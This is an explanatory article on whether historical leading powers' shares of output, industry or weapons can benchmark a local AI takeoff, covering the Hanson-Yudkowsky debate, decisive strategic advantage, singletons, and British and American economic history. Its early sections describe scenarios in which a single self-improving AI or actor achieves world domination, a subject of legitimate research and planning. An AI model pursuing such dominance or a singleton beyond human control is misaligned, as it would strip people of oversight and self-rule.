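# Historical shares held by leading powers as benchmarks for a local AI takeoff

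## What a local takeoff is and which share to measure

A local AI takeoff is a hypothetical scenario in which one country, company or AI system pulls far ahead of everyone else while AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a global takeoff, by contrast, the new capability spreads over many actors. An actor that is far enough ahead might be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world, and people who plan for AI would like to know how far is far enough. They might ask, for example, whether a company would be dominant if it owned 40% of the world's compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems), or whether a country would be if it produced 60% of the world's goods and services.

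Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so writers estimate its scale from past leaders such as industrial Britain, the United States after 1945, Standard Oil, and the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Much of the difficulty with these comparisons would remain even with accurate figures, because a quarter of world output, most of one country's oil refining and every atomic bomb on Earth are shares of different things, and each leader faced different rivals.

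### Speed, continuity and locality

People use the word "takeoff" in conflicting ways. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen senses, several of which describe different properties of the same event.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the speed of a takeoff by the time between the first roughly human-level system and one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. He called the takeoff fast if that took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

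Continuity is how closely progress during the climb follows the earlier trend. Katja Grace, who studies past technological jumps, measures a break from the trend by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be much faster than recent growth. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, whereas countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on the economics of an AI lead.

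Whether a takeoff is local depends on who ends up with the gains, which neither its speed nor its continuity determines. A takeoff could be fast and global if the whole world economy sped up together. Gradual progress could also leave one actor dominant, as Kokotajlo (2019) argues by analogy with historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, describes a mixed case, where AI advances gradually until it nears human-level general intelligence and one system then pulls ahead quickly.

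Speed does affect how local a takeoff is through lead time, the time a follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. If the lead is six months, a follower has no chance to copy anything during a takeoff that lasts a week, but plenty of chances during one that lasts twenty years. Even in the slower takeoff, the leader may still find ways to widen the gap.

### The 2008 debate

Whether a takeoff would be local became a separate dispute in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI in a long series of blog posts. The posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which also includes the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI that very rapidly improves itself.

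Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and offered the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as the nearest real case. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built the mouse and a working hypertext system. Its stated aim was to use computers to improve its own work. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

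Yudkowsky instead expected "a fast, local increase in capability". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes this phrase from the debate. He meant that within weeks or hours, one AI would rewrite its own code, become better at rewriting it, and surpass everything else. He later conceded that his argument would hold nearly as well if the rise took two years, so its speed mattered less to him than whether it happened in a single system.

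Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the mechanism. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when earlier wins help with later ones, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list, said "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title for it, and added that it also matters how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

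Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which past event AI would resemble. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, while the inventors of farming and industry gained far less over their neighbours. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily from those later inventors. He had already made a related argument from trade in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), where he counted a "local singularity" among several visions of a future in which some part of the economy hardly depends on the rest, and objected that the worldwide division of labour made people rich. Yudkowsky replied in 2011 that AI projects of the day behaved more like separate species than like trading partners, since each wrote its own code and took little from the others. That description fits less well now. Forethought point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built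 its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques that American companies had developed.

Hanson has argued that AI could make the economy double within months, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* records, but he doubted that one project would do this alone. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. Popular accounts often present their disagreement as one about speed instead. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, for instance, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual takeoff over decades or centuries.

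The motion for the 2011 debate was about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson gave rough benchmarks. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer to doing so, but its parts depended on each other and on a large economy around them. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking territory, and the other half from neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Only the first humans displaced nearly all their rivals. These are one economist's summary judgements in a live debate, with no data series behind them, but they set the pattern for later, more careful comparisons of historical shares.

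### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Assigning a percentage to dominance requires a definition, and most writers use Bostrom's. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage, as Forethought quote him, when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition depends on what the actor could do, so an actor may have the advantage and never use it, which is why Bostrom took an interest in the American nuclear monopoly.

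The threshold for a decisive strategic advantage is high. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that it depends on the situation, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from the threat of destruction. Being able to destroy its rivals' cities does not by itself give a country control over those rivals, and it may first have to be safe from their present and future weapons. So no fixed share of anything is itself a decisive strategic advantage, and a share is at best evidence of one in a given world against given rivals.

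A singleton is an outcome, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A singleton may contain any number of people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

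An agency with a decisive lead in AI could form a singleton by using its technology to stop others from catching up. Bostrom also describes routes to a singleton in which nobody gets ahead, for example if all advanced societies come to share the same basic values, or if enough of them adopt a moral code that rewards its followers and enforces itself. Shares of output or compute are relevant to the first route but hardly to the others.

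### Two different things to learn from a precedent

Writers can use a past leader's share to estimate either how large a share dominance requires or how large a share a technological lead can produce. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Forethought uses Britain to estimate what a lead produces. It takes an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output during the Industrial Revolution and asks where a similar rise would put the United States or China. The calculation doesn't depend on whether Britain dominated anybody at its peak. People who cite the American monopoly on atomic bombs are usually asking instead what the United States gained from it in dealings with the Soviet Union. The monopoly doesn't show how fast a leader in a new technology can outgrow other economies.

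An argument from history that an AI lead would bring dominance has to show both that the lead would produce a certain share and that a share of that size would be enough. The evidence for these two steps may have to come from different precedents, and the second step is easy to leave out. For example, a calculation that the leader would reach 70% of world output does not show what a share of that size would be enough to achieve.

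### Four choices behind every share

Hanson wanted to measure an AI's power by its total capacity to do things, "something like economic product", because that seemed to him the simplest overall measure. Yudkowsky's account of the origin of life suggests a problem with this measure. The first molecule that copied itself weighed almost nothing, yet all life descends from it. In Yudkowsky's view, the search for better designs that copying started was what mattered, and the quantity of matter was only a way to measure its success. If AI is like that, the eventual winner might have a negligible share of world output just before takeoff, and nobody would be able to predict its rise from economic statistics. Output would still be a reasonable way to describe the result afterwards.

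A company's share can differ greatly depending on what is measured. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It would eventually control close to 100% of the world's cognitive labour, counting AI and human thinking together and adjusting for quality. If the company also acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, it would hold only about 0.25% of the world's total, because the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Which share matters more depends on what the company is trying to do and which resource it would run short of first.

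A leader's share depends on whom it is measured against. The total may cover the whole world, a home market, or just the leader and its nearest rival. The same share can also mean very different leads. A leader with 40% is barely ahead if its nearest rival has 35%, but it is forty times as large as any rival if the other 60% is split evenly among sixty actors. It also matters whether the others act together. Forethought's threshold of 50% of world output for outgrowing everyone else assumes that the countries left behind trade with one another as a bloc. A smaller share might be enough if they cooperate less.

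A state, a company and an alliance with equal shares are not equally able to use them. The United States produces about 25% of world output. Together with its allies it produces more than half, but many governments would have to agree on how to use that combined share. Even the American share is not under the control of a single decision-maker. American companies compete to sell abroad, which spreads technology that a government seeking dominance would want to keep at home. Forethought judges that a company is likely to be better coordinated than a country, but a company's government can regulate it, sue it or take it over.

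A peak share in one year is weaker evidence than a share that lasted decades, unless the leader can do something irreversible at the peak. The agency Bostrom describes, which stops others from catching up, would be doing this. In Forethought's example, a country that was temporarily far ahead might claim most of the solar energy available in space, and so keep its lead after rivals had copied its technology. Some writers measure the lead in years instead of as a share, as Christiano does when he compares AI with the Industrial Revolution.

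### Measuring output, and turning shares into ratios

Two of the four precedents are shares of world output. To calculate world output, statisticians have to convert each country's GDP, the value of the goods and services it produces in a year, from its own currency into a common one. The two standard options are market exchange rates, at which currencies trade, and purchasing power parity (PPP) rates, at which the same basket of goods would cost the same in both countries.

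Suppose a basket of goods costs $100 in the United States and 400 pesos in another country, and a dollar trades for 8 pesos. If that country produces 8 trillion pesos' worth of goods and services, its output is $1 trillion at market rates and $2 trillion at PPP, because a peso buys twice as much at home as the market rate implies.

Market rates better measure what a country can buy from others, such as imported chips or foreign companies, while PPP better measures how much it makes and does at home, including the work it pays soldiers and engineers to do. Market-rate shares also swing with currencies. Japan's looked very large in the 1990s partly because the yen was so strong. The American share of 25% is at market rates. At PPP it is well below that, and China's economy is larger than America's. There are no market rates of the modern kind for 1700 or 1820, so Britain's early shares rest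 on PPP reconstructions by economic historians, with wide margins of error. Applying a rise from such a series to a market-rate share for the United States mixes the two measures.

The other tool is the leader-to-rest ratio, which is the leader's amount divided by everyone else's combined. If *s* is the leader's share written as a fraction, the ratio is *r* = *s* / (1 − *s*), and converting back gives *s* = *r* / (1 + *r*). A share of 25% is a ratio of 1 to 3. Forethought gave China, with a share of around 20%, a ratio of 1 to 4.

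We include the ratio of the leader's output to the rest of the world's for questions about growth. Shares are hard to use for this because they cannot exceed 100%, and doubling a 60% share would give 120%. The ratio has no upper limit, and if the leader's output grows by a larger factor than the rest of the world's, the ratio is multiplied by the first factor divided by the second. The table shows what happens when the leader's growth factor is twice everyone else's.

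| Leader's share at the start | Leader-to-rest ratio | Ratio after doubling | Share after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |

Doubling the ratio of an actor's output to the rest of the world's nearly doubles a small actor's share but raises a large actor's share only a little, even though the rest of the world falls just as far behind in relative terms. "An eightfold rise" is therefore ambiguous. A country that goes from 2% to 16% of world output has multiplied its share by 8 and its ratio by about 9.3, and a writer who applies that rise to a bigger country has to choose which of the two to multiply.

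### The four precedents

Britain industrialised first, and between the late eighteenth and late nineteenth centuries it grew from a small part of the world economy into the leading industrial power. The United States emerged from the Second World War with its factories intact and an exceptionally large share of world output, while much of Europe and Japan lay in ruins. Standard Oil refined most of America's oil in the late nineteenth century and remained dominant until the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. From the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs.

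## Britain's industrial lead from 1760 to 1900

Around 1860 Britain produced more than half of the world's iron and about a fifth of the world's manufactured goods, but less than a tenth of total world output. A benchmark based on Britain's share can therefore vary widely depending on which of these measures is used.

### Britain's share on each measure

The shares of world GDP below come from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (OECD, 2001), which compares countries at purchasing power parity. The manufacturing shares are Paul Bairoch's 1982 estimates, as reprinted in Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). The figures for iron, coal and cotton come from the section "Britain as Hegemon?" in Kennedy's book. "Britain" here means the United Kingdom, including all of Ireland.

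| Date | World GDP (Maddison) | World manufacturing (Bairoch) | Single industries (Kennedy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1% | – | – |
| 1700 | 3% | – | – |
| 1750 | – | 1.9% | – |
| 1800 | – | 4.3% | – |
| 1820 | 5% | – | – |
| 1830 | – | 9.5% | – |
| 1860 | – | 19.9% | Iron 53%, coal 50%, raw cotton used just under 50% |
| 1870 | 9% | – | – |
| 1880 | – | 22.9% | – |
| 1900 | – | 18.5% | – |
| 1913 | 8% | 13.6% | – |

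The columns differ mostly in how much of Asia's output they include. Farming made up most of the world economy in 1820, and China and India had most of the farmers. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP* puts the two countries' combined share at half until the early nineteenth century. Bairoch's total leaves out farming but includes handicrafts, so it still counts the work of millions of Chinese and Indian hand weavers. Little of their work counts toward the totals for pig iron or coal, where Britain produced about as much as everyone else combined. Kennedy quotes an estimate that Britain, with 2% of the world's people, had 40–45% of the world's capacity in modern industries. Bairoch puts Britain's share of the new-technology industries around the middle of the century at about two-thirds.

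Older histories also give higher numbers for manufacturing as a whole. One quoted on The Victorian Web puts Britain's share of world manufactures in 1840 at a little under a third, while Bairoch's series implies between 10% and 20%. That history names the United States as Britain's chief rival, but Bairoch had China making about as much as Britain even in 1860, so the history presumably leaves out most Asian handicrafts. It also gives Britain two-thirds of the world's coal, while Kennedy gives it half, so a mid-century share may be off by a third even for a product that people weighed and taxed.

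### How the estimates were made

Maddison calculated a country's GDP before about 1820 by multiplying its population by an estimated income per head. Where records were poor, he often started from an assumed subsistence income of about $400 a year in 1990 prices and adjusted it for signs of prosperity such as the size of towns. Broadberry says in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, a survey of later work, that Maddison's data contained much "guesstimation" for the years before 1870 and covered only a few benchmark years before the nineteenth century. Maddison first produced world figures for 1500 as a rough backdrop, mainly to show how sharply growth sped up after 1820.

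Errors about Britain's own starting point matter more than errors about Asia. If the true output of China and India in 1820 was a fifth lower than Maddison estimated, Britain's share that year was 5.8% instead of 5.2%. Maddison put the United Kingdom's income in 1500 at $714 a head, but later reconstructions from English farm, wage and tax records give more than $1,000 for England. If income was similar across the whole kingdom, and the world total stayed the same, Britain's share in 1500 would have been about 1.6%, and it would have risen five- to sixfold by 1870 instead of eightfold.

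Bairoch estimated each country's manufacturing output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, a textbook that reprints this index, calls the data "far from perfect". A country's total output is its score multiplied by its population. In 1860 Britain scored 64 and China 4, but China had about fourteen times as many people, so Bairoch's estimates of their shares of world manufacturing were nearly equal, at 19.9% for Britain and 19.7% for China. China's score of 4 could be rounded from anything between 3.5 and 4.5, so rounding alone could change its total by up to an eighth in either direction.

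Bairoch gives Britain 1.9% of world manufacturing in 1750, while Maddison's series gives it roughly 3% of world GDP. If both were right, Britain would have been weaker in manufacturing than in the rest of its economy, which is unlikely for a country that already exported woollens and metal goods. More likely, Bairoch and Maddison disagreed about how poor Asia was. Bairoch puts China's manufacturing output per head at four-fifths of Britain's in 1750, while Maddison puts Chinese income per head at about half of Britain's in 1700. The twelvefold rise in Britain's manufacturing share between 1750 and 1880 depends heavily on Bairoch's low figure for 1750.

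### How much of the rise was population

A country's share of world GDP equals its share of world population multiplied by its income per head relative to the world average. It can therefore gain share by becoming richer or more populous relative to the rest of the world. Maddison's figures, rounded, are as follows.

| Year | Britain's share of world population | Income per head (world average = 1) | Share of world GDP |
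|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.9% | 1.3 | 1.1% |
| 1700 | 1.4% | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| 1820 | 2.0% | 2.6 | 5.2% |
| 1870 | 2.5% | 3.7 | 9% |

Between 1500 and 1870, Britain's share of population rose by a factor of about 2.7 and its relative income by a factor of about 2.9. The two factors multiply to give the eightfold rise, so population accounts for about half of it. The split is nearly the same starting from 1700, with factors of about 1.7 and 1.8.

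The starting date matters even more than population. This series shows an eightfold rise, like the one Forethought applies to AI, only when measured from 1500, more than two and a half centuries before James Watt patented his improved steam engine. From 1700 the rise is only about threefold, and part of that also came before the factories. Industry probably caused some of the population growth, since growing towns and imported food allowed Britain to support more people. But for the effect of a technological lead on output per person, a factor closer to two than to eight is a better benchmark.

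### What the lead bought

The Royal Navy was already usually the largest in the world before 1815. In the eighty years after the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, no country or combination of countries seriously challenged it. Kennedy thinks it was at times as powerful as the next three or four navies together, even though it had fewer ships than before. This was also cheap. The armed services used only 2–3% of national output for fifty years after 1815. (Political scientists have since proposed numerical thresholds for dominance at sea and overall, which come up more often in arguments about the United States after 1945.)

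The British Empire grew by about 100,000 square miles a year between 1815 and 1865. Much of this happened in what Kennedy calls a "power-political vacuum", where British traders and settlers met no other great power, so it is unclear how much of the expansion was due to industry and how much to the absence of competitors. Industrial weapons did make conquest easier, and Kennedy gives two examples in the section *The Eclipse of the Non-European World*. In 1841 and 1842, British forces took the *Nemesis*, an iron steam gunboat, up China's rivers. At the Battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, troops with machine guns and modern rifles killed 11,000 men in half a morning and lost 48 of their own.

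In 1860, Britain had about a fifth of the world's commerce, two-fifths of the trade in manufactured goods, and over a third of the merchant ships. British mills sent India 1 million yards of cotton cloth in 1814 and 995 million in 1870, putting many Indian producers out of business. Britain's income from foreign investments rose from £8 million a year in the late 1830s to more than £50 million in the 1870s.

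Despite Britain's industrial lead, its terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) worsened for much of the first half of the nineteenth century. This happened because mechanisation made cotton goods cheaper and competition between British mills passed the saving on to foreign buyers. A single firm controlling Britain's dominant cotton industry would have kept more of that saving.

Its industrial lead did not give Britain command over the other great powers. Britain had little influence on the war over Piedmont in 1859 that began the unification of Italy, and it stayed out when Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. British fleets could put pressure on Portugal or the Ottoman Empire, which had important coasts, but the army was small and mostly overseas. The Crimean War against Russia in the 1850s strained the whole military system even though Britain had allies.

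Britain may not have dominated Europe because a fifth of world manufacturing was too little, or because it never tried, and the two explanations imply different benchmarks. Kennedy argues that the economy was probably less mobilised for war in the mid-Victorian years than at any time since the early seventeenth century, and that mobilising it fully would have taken a great upheaval. Free traders considered armies unproductive, and most British governments thought the other powers balanced each other well enough without Britain's help. Since a decisive strategic advantage depends on what an actor could do, British policy in the 1860s is weak evidence about whether its industry could have supported something more ambitious. It is better evidence that an economic lead does not automatically turn into military power, even over several decades.

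Total GDP would be a poor guide to either question. Kennedy doubts that Britain's GDP was ever the largest in the world in the decades after 1815, since China's population was so much bigger. He argues that this mattered little because peasants eat most of what they grow, which leaves a state with little surplus for weapons or investment. In *The Shifting Balance of World Forces*, he considers energy from coal and other modern fuels perhaps the best measure of industrialisation. In 1860 Britain used five times as much of this energy as Prussia or the United States, six times as much as France, and 155 times as much as Russia. But Russia remained a great power that Britain could not simply command.

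Britain's industrial lead over a particular opponent seems to predict what it could impose on that opponent better than its share of world manufacturing does. On Bairoch's index for 1860, Britain had about three times as much manufacturing per head as France and sixteen times as much as China. It could impose treaties on China but negotiated with France. By the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, Britain's share of world manufacturing had been falling for years, but the difference in firepower between British and Sudanese forces was greater than ever. Geography, alliances and state organisation also differed between these cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of industry.

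### The bans on artisans and machines

Parliament tried for more than a century to keep British industrial techniques from spreading abroad. A 1718 act made it a crime to recruit artisans for work abroad, and artisans who ignored an official warning to return could lose their right to inherit property in Britain. In 1750 Parliament increased the penalties and banned the export of tools for making wool and silk. It extended the ban to cotton and linen tools in 1774, to models and plans of textile machines in 1781, and to many tools of the iron industry in 1785.

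People got around these laws fairly easily. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 without revealing his trade. He carried no drawings, so a customs officer would have had nothing to find. He rebuilt the spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island, where they were running by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machinery in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his family's workshops later supplied much of the continent. Smugglers also shipped machines in parts or under false labels.

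Parliament repealed the ban on emigrating artisans in 1824, after a committee heard how little it achieved. From 1825 the government licensed exports of many machines, and in 1843 it lifted the remaining ban. By then, textile manufacturers wanted to keep new machines from foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted foreign customers. The machine makers pointed out that British mechanics were now free to go abroad and build the same machines there. The repeal was also part of Britain's broader move to free trade, which removed protective tariffs and the laws that favoured British shipping.

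How much the bans delayed other countries is hard to tell. Those countries began mechanised spinning within about a generation of Britain, but they might have taken as long to find the coal, capital and skilled workers without any ban. Britain did not immediately lose its lead by letting the technology go. In Bairoch's series, its share of manufacturing more than doubled between 1830 and 1860, the period in which the last controls ended.

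### How the United States and Germany caught up

Britain's share of world manufacturing peaked in 1880 on Bairoch's figures, while Kennedy puts Britain's relative peak around 1860. Macmillan's textbook table *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, which matches Bairoch's shares, helps explain the difference.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
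| United States | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| Germany | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| China and South Asia | 28.3% | 15.3% | 7.9% |

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose by three percentage points between 1860 and 1880, but its lead over the United States shrank from 2.8 times American output to 1.6 times. Britain's share could rise because the shares of China and South Asia were falling so quickly, partly because of competition from British cloth. World share alone was therefore a misleading measure of Britain's lead in 1880, since the countries that would overtake it were already growing faster.

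When Britain was overtaken also depends on the measure. On Maddison's figures, American GDP passed Britain's in the early 1870s. American manufacturing output passed Britain's between 1880 and 1900, but output per head did so only between 1900 and 1913. By 1913 Germany was slightly ahead of Britain in total manufacturing, with 14.8% of the world total to Britain's 13.6%, and its GDP was also a little higher according to Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals*. German manufacturing per head was still about a quarter lower than Britain's. Britain's own manufacturing per head rose by 80% between 1860 and 1913, but its share of world output fell because bigger countries adopted the same techniques.

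British investors sent about £6 million a year abroad in the decade after 1815 and £75 million a year in the early 1870s. Much of it built railways, ports and factories for countries that later competed with Britain. Kennedy adds that railways, a British invention, helped large landlocked territories more than they helped Britain, an island that already had cheap transport by sea.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay about a simulated economic race between two blocs, uses Britain as an example of a lead that spread to others despite efforts to prevent it, and asks what would have to be different for AI. The essay tests 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40–60% of them, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly capital adjusts, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Nearly all of these cases involved AI speeding up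 its own development, but in 82 the leader got there by accumulation alone, in most cases by investing its AI income in more computing infrastructure at home. Victorian investors sent a large part of their profits abroad instead. The percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. The model also leaves out third countries, which is a serious omission for a comparison with Britain, whose capital and skills went to many countries at once.

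### Leading industries or economy-wide adoption

The standard explanation for Britain's rise is that it dominated cotton textiles, the most important new industry of its time. According to this leading-sector account, a country where most of a fast-growing industry's innovations occur earns monopoly profits until others learn to copy them. These profits make it the leading economy, and it declines when the industry becomes routine and it fails to dominate the next one. The leading industries are usually listed as cotton, then steel, chemicals and cars. If this account is right, a country's share of one advanced industry would be a good measure of its prospects.

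The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that this gets the mechanism wrong. He thinks general-purpose technologies change the ranking of great powers. These technologies keep improving, have uses throughout the economy, and become more valuable as people invent things to go with them. No country monopolises such a technology. The advantage goes to the country that spreads it through the most industries, and the largest gains come late. His standard example is electricity. Usable industrial dynamos existed in the 1870s, but electrification took about five decades to show up in overall productivity.

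The two accounts imply different patterns of growth in Britain between 1780 and 1840. If cotton profits drove the rise, growth should have jumped soon after the spinning inventions of the 1760s and 1770s, mainly in textiles. Ding argues in his doctoral thesis of the same title that the surge came later. He gives more weight to iron, which became cheap enough to use for machines, engines, bridges and rails, and so raised productivity in many industries.

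He argues that Britain gained more than its neighbours because more of its people could work with the new machinery. France had good scientists and could obtain British machines, but it lacked mechanics to install, repair and adapt them, which limited their use. Britain's advantage came more from the average engineering skill of a large number of workers than from a few famous inventors.

Bairoch's series fits Ding's timing reasonably well. Britain's share of world manufacturing rose by 2.4 percentage points between 1750 and 1800, 5.2 points between 1800 and 1830, and 10.4 points between 1830 and 1860. The later American and German cases also partly support Ding. Germany dominated the new chemical industry, a favourite example of the leading-sector account, but by 1913 the United States had about 50% more manufacturing per head than Germany.

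The British evidence doesn't settle the matter, however. Ding's thesis lists iron and steam as candidates for both leading sectors and general-purpose technologies, so a finding that iron was important weakens the claim that cotton was the leading sector more than it weakens the leading-sector account itself. The timing is also ambiguous, because cotton was still mechanising in the 1830s, when power looms replaced hand weavers, and British mills still used nearly half of the world's raw cotton in 1860. Cotton could have paid for much of the expansion while iron spread the gains.

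If Ding is even partly right, Britain's 53% share of world iron production is less informative than it looks, because it doesn't show how well British industry used the iron. His account also suggests that mechanics were harder to replace than machines, yet Parliament let mechanics leave from 1824 and restricted machine exports until 1843.

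## The United States' share of world output after 1945

In 1945 the United States probably produced nearer to a third than a half of the world's output, measured at purchasing power parity. The standard estimate for 1950 is 27%. Many accounts of American power begin with the claim that the 1945 share was half, which is roughly right for factory goods.

### Where the claim comes from

The most frequently quoted document is the State Department's *Review of Current Trends*, a planning paper that the diplomat George Kennan wrote in February 1948. In it he said that Americans had "about 50% of the world's wealth but only 6.3% of its population". He gave no source for the figure and did not define wealth. The sentence comes from his section on the Far East, where he argued that Americans were "greatly over-extended" in their thinking about what they could achieve there. He expected the gap in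 wealth to cause envy and resentment, and concluded that the United States should show restraint in Asia.

Other versions of the claim are about manufacturing. *US Militarization and GDP* (2013), a blog post by a sociology teacher, quotes David McNally's book *Global Slump*, which says that American manufacturing made up "fully half of world output" at the end of the war. A reader could easily drop the word "manufacturing" from that. *General-Purpose Technology and the Dominance of Nations* (Parameshwara and Gupta, 2025), a report on AI policy, gives the United States 50% of global manufacturing by 1945 and treats it as a result of adopting electricity early.

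According to Kennedy's *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, more than half of the world's manufacturing took place in the United States at the end of the war, but the country produced only about a third of the world's goods of all types.

Electricity explains at most part of the United States' high share after 1945. In Bairoch's series, the American share of world manufacturing was 39% in 1928, when American factories had largely electrified. It fell to 31% in 1938, during the Depression, and was 45% in 1953. The rise after 1938 came from an American recovery and from a war that wrecked German and Japanese industry, so using the 1945 peak to estimate how much a new technology can raise a country's share will produce an overestimate.

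### Why the estimates differ

Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) puts the American share of world GDP at 27.3% in 1950, at purchasing power parity. A country with half of the world's manufacturing can still have a GDP share this low. If factories accounted for a sixth of world output, a country with half of that sixth and 23% of everything else would have a little over 27% of the total.

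Wealth, unlike output, is a stock that people build up over many years. Bombing and occupation had destroyed much of the housing and machinery of Europe and East Asia, and the United States held about two-thirds of the world's gold reserves. Its share of wealth could easily have been higher than its share of output. But nobody in 1948 had a reliable inventory of the world's property, so Kennan's figure was presumably a rough guess.

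The choice of exchange rates makes an even bigger difference. *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (Lawrence, 2018) reports that the United States still had about 40% of world output in 1960 at market rates. Maddison's figures for 1950 and 1973 imply about 25% for 1960 at purchasing power parity. The ratio of U.S. output to the rest of the world's was therefore about 2 to 3 at market rates, double the ratio of about 1 to 3 at purchasing power parity.

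The date also matters, but Maddison's tables have no world total for 1945. If American output was a tenth higher in 1945 than in 1950 because of war production, an American share of one half would require output elsewhere to have been 59% below its 1950 level, and then to have grown by about 19% a year for five years. This is hard to believe, since much of Latin America, Africa and India saw little fighting. On the same assumption about American output, the American share was 34% if output elsewhere was a fifth below its 1950 level, and 38% if it was a third below. Fortune's *Ray Dalio sees a pattern that shows China killing America's economy* (2026), which uses a later version of Maddison's data, similarly puts the post-war peak at nearly a third.

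The popular claim may still be defensible at market rates. A share of 34% means that America produced about 0.52 times as much as the rest of the world. Using market rates doubled this ratio in 1960, and the same doubling here would give a share of about 51%. This calculation is very rough, because the price gap between America and other countries may have been different in 1945, and because governments controlled their currencies so tightly that few people could trade at the official rates.

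### The share from 1913 to 2026

The purchasing power figures below up to 2001 are from Maddison, and the market-rate figures up to 2017 are from Lawrence. For 2026, Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives the IMF's October forecasts of American GDP, $32.6 trillion, and of world GDP at market rates. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world GDP at $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity. American GDP is the same on both measures because the conversion uses American prices.

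| Year | Purchasing power parity | Market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 18.9% | – |
| 1950 | 27.3% | – |
| 1960 | – | 40% |
| 1970 | – | 39% |
| 1973 | 22.1% | – |
| 1980 | – | 26% |
| 1990 | – | 26% |
| 2000 (market), 2001 (PPP) | 21.4% | 31% |
| 2010 | – | 23% |
| 2017 | – | 24% |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 15% | about 25% |

The United States' share of world output rose 8.4 percentage points between 1913 and 1950, while Western Europe's fell 6.8 points and China's fell 4.3. American growth averaged a respectable but not exceptional 2.8% a year, while Germany's averaged only 0.3% and China's output did not grow. From 1950 to 1973 the American economy grew faster, at 3.9% a year, but still lost share because Western Europe grew at 4.8% and Japan at 9.3%. Much of the American share in 1950 was therefore temporary. It depended on other industrial countries being unable to use skills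 and institutions they already had, and they recovered within a generation. An AI leader whose rivals had lost nothing would have to gain a similar share entirely through its own growth.

Lawrence attributes the long decline at market rates to growth elsewhere. That growth can't explain most of the fall from 39% to 26% in the 1970s, since the share at purchasing power parity hardly changed between 1973 and 2001. The dollar lost much of its value against the mark and the yen after its link to gold broke down in 1971, which made foreign output worth more in dollars. The 39% figure is also uncertain, as GZERO Media (2017), citing the World Bank, gives 36.4% for 1970.

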